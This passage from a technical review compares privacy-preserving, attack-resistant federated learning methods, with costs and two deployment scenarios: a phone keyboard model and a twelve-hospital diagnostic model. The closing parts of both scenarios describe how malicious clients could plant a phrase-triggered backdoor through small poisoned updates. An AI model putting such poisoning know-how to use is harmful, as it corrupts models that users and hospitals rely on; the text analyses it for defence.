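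Later work avoids part of the cost by changing the assumptions. In CafCor, by Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, each pair of clients shares a secret seed and adds noise that cancels between them, as the masks do in secure aggregation. The server filters the noisy updates with a faster robust rule, and most of the noise disappears from the total. For privacy that protects a client's whole dataset, the errors are of the order of

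$$\underbrace{\frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{noise added separately}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{(f+1)\,d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{CafCor}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{trusted server, no attackers}}$$

With 100 clients and five attackers, CafCor's error is about six times that of a trusted server, compared with 100 times for separately added noise. In a test at that scale, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits, the same as plain averaging with a trusted server and no attackers. Training with separately added noise reached roughly 30% at best. But these comparisons used $\varepsilon$ between 26 and 40, which gives very weak privacy.

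*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) removes the server altogether. Small committees of clients compute a median by repeatedly counting how many hidden values lie below a chosen point, and they add noise to the counts instead of the updates. The protocol tolerates up to a quarter of clients being malicious, and the experiments included up to a million participants. The median would still filter out the update of a lone client with specialised data.

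The theorem concerns how well a model fits its training data. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) also qualifies it, showing that when privacy is already strong, adding noise narrows the gap between performance on training data and on new data, though the poorer fit to the training data remains.

Noise can reduce detection most for rare classes. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (Tory, Ali and colleagues, 2026) combined noise with the median in a network intrusion detector. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the model detected 52.5% of one rare attack type and 20% of another, with or without malicious clients. The 20% figure is very imprecise because it represents one detection out of five examples. With less noise, at $\varepsilon = 3$, detection of the second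 type rose to between 80% and 100%, which suggests that noise, not the median, was the main cause of the low detection rate.

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) reports a similar loss under attack. With a robust rule, adding privacy noise lowered the F1 score for the minority class from 0.393 to 0.119. Plain averaging without attackers or noise reached 0.722.

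### Time, memory and access to updates

| Measure | Cost to honest clients | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-based selection | less influence for unusual data | scoring time, often a root dataset |
| Secure aggregation | generating masks, repeating failed rounds | no way to tell which client is faulty |
| Robust aggregation rule | less influence for distant updates | access to updates, a guess at the number of attackers |
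| Attack-specific defence | a penalty for resembling the attack | a separate component to maintain for each attack |

Secure aggregation does not reduce an unusual client's influence, because the total is the same as without masks. The extra work for clients is generating the masks. In a round with 1,000 clients and a million-parameter model, each client generates about a billion pseudorandom numbers.

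OptiGradTrust indicates how much time elaborate trust scoring on visible updates can add. In a simulation with ten clients, local training took 118.3 seconds per round and scoring took 12.3 seconds, or 10.4% of the training time. Computing Shapley values took almost all of the scoring time. But the 118.3 seconds is the total for all ten clients. If they trained in parallel on similar machines, each would need about 12 seconds, and scoring would roughly double the length of a round.

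In a separate comparison, a complete run took 8.8% longer than plain averaging. That figure comes from a single run, in which FLTrust was faster than plain averaging, so chance variation may be about as large as the difference. Peak GPU memory was 18.6 gigabytes, compared with about 4.2 for the other methods. Clients sent no extra data. The earlier measurements showed that scoring encrypted updates takes far more resources.

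### A keyboard model on ten million phones

Suppose a company trains a keyboard model for 5,000 rounds, each using 1,000 phones from a pool of 10 million. Each phone takes part 0.5 times on average, so the server cannot build up a reputation for it. In this setting, trust means checking at registration that each phone is real and limiting how often it may take part.

The second check matters because attackers can be online more often than honest users. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a robust rule's limit applies to the clients active in a round, not to the whole population. If 0.1% of phones are malicious and always available, while only 5% of honest phones are available at any time, attackers make up about 2% of the available phones. A round of 1,000 phones then contains about 20 attackers instead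 of one.

The company can combine random selection with secure aggregation and a proof that each update is within a length limit $B$. Twenty attackers in a round of 1,000 clients can then shift the average by at most $B/50$. Large rounds also hide each user among many others and make a malicious majority unlikely. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) describes the danger of such a majority when robust rules are applied to only a sample of clients. If 20% of clients are attackers, about one in 157 rounds of ten clients has a malicious majority. In rounds of 1,000, the chance is negligible.

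Averaging lets people who write in a minority language keep some influence, whereas a median could remove it. The limit on update length should be loose enough not to shrink their updates much. If the company also wants differential privacy, each phone can add a small share of the noise before masking its update.

The main remaining risk is a backdoor that many phones introduce through small changes over many rounds, especially one triggered by a phrase that few honest users type. Weak registration makes this much easier, because fake phones can then exceed 10% of the total. Honest users may also have poisoned text on their phones. The company can test each model before release, but it cannot test every phrase.

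### A diagnostic model shared by twelve hospitals

Twelve hospitals can know one another by name, sign contracts and take part in every round, so reputation scoring is feasible. But the group should investigate a low score before excluding a hospital. The cause may be a faulty scanner, a dishonest employee or unusual patients, and the hospital's staff can help find out which.

With twelve clients, Bulyan can tolerate two attackers, Krum four and the median five. Centred clipping is the better choice for a group that includes a specialist hospital, because its drawbacks were small in Malkani's tests. Malkani advises against weighting hospitals by patient numbers in the robust aggregation step if one hospital holds more than half of the records, and recommends monitoring accuracy at each hospital separately.

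If the hospitals trust an audited coordinator to see their updates, it can run centred clipping directly. Otherwise, the method can in principle work with secure aggregation, because all hospitals know the previous combined update $v$ and each can prove that its new update lies within $\tau$ of $v$ before masking it. One dishonest hospital can then shift the result by at most $\tau/12$ in a round. The server could not identify which hospital sent a harmful update within the limit, so the group would have to give up individual scores or accept the overhead of one of the encrypted scoring systems.

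Differential privacy is harder to use with a few clients than with many phones. Hiding whether a particular client took part requires about 83 times as much noise in an equally weighted average with 12 clients as with 1,000, for the same limit on update length and the same level of privacy. Protecting individual patients' records instead requires less noise, but given Tory and colleagues' results, it seems worth first testing how that noise affects the model's performance on the rare disease.

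A dishonest hospital can still use its one-twelfth of the weight in every round to plant a backdoor. Each hospital can test a new version on its own patients, including those with rare diseases, before adopting it, and the group can return to an earlier version if accuracy has fallen. These tests would show if the model had stopped recognising a rare disease, but they would not detect a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows.
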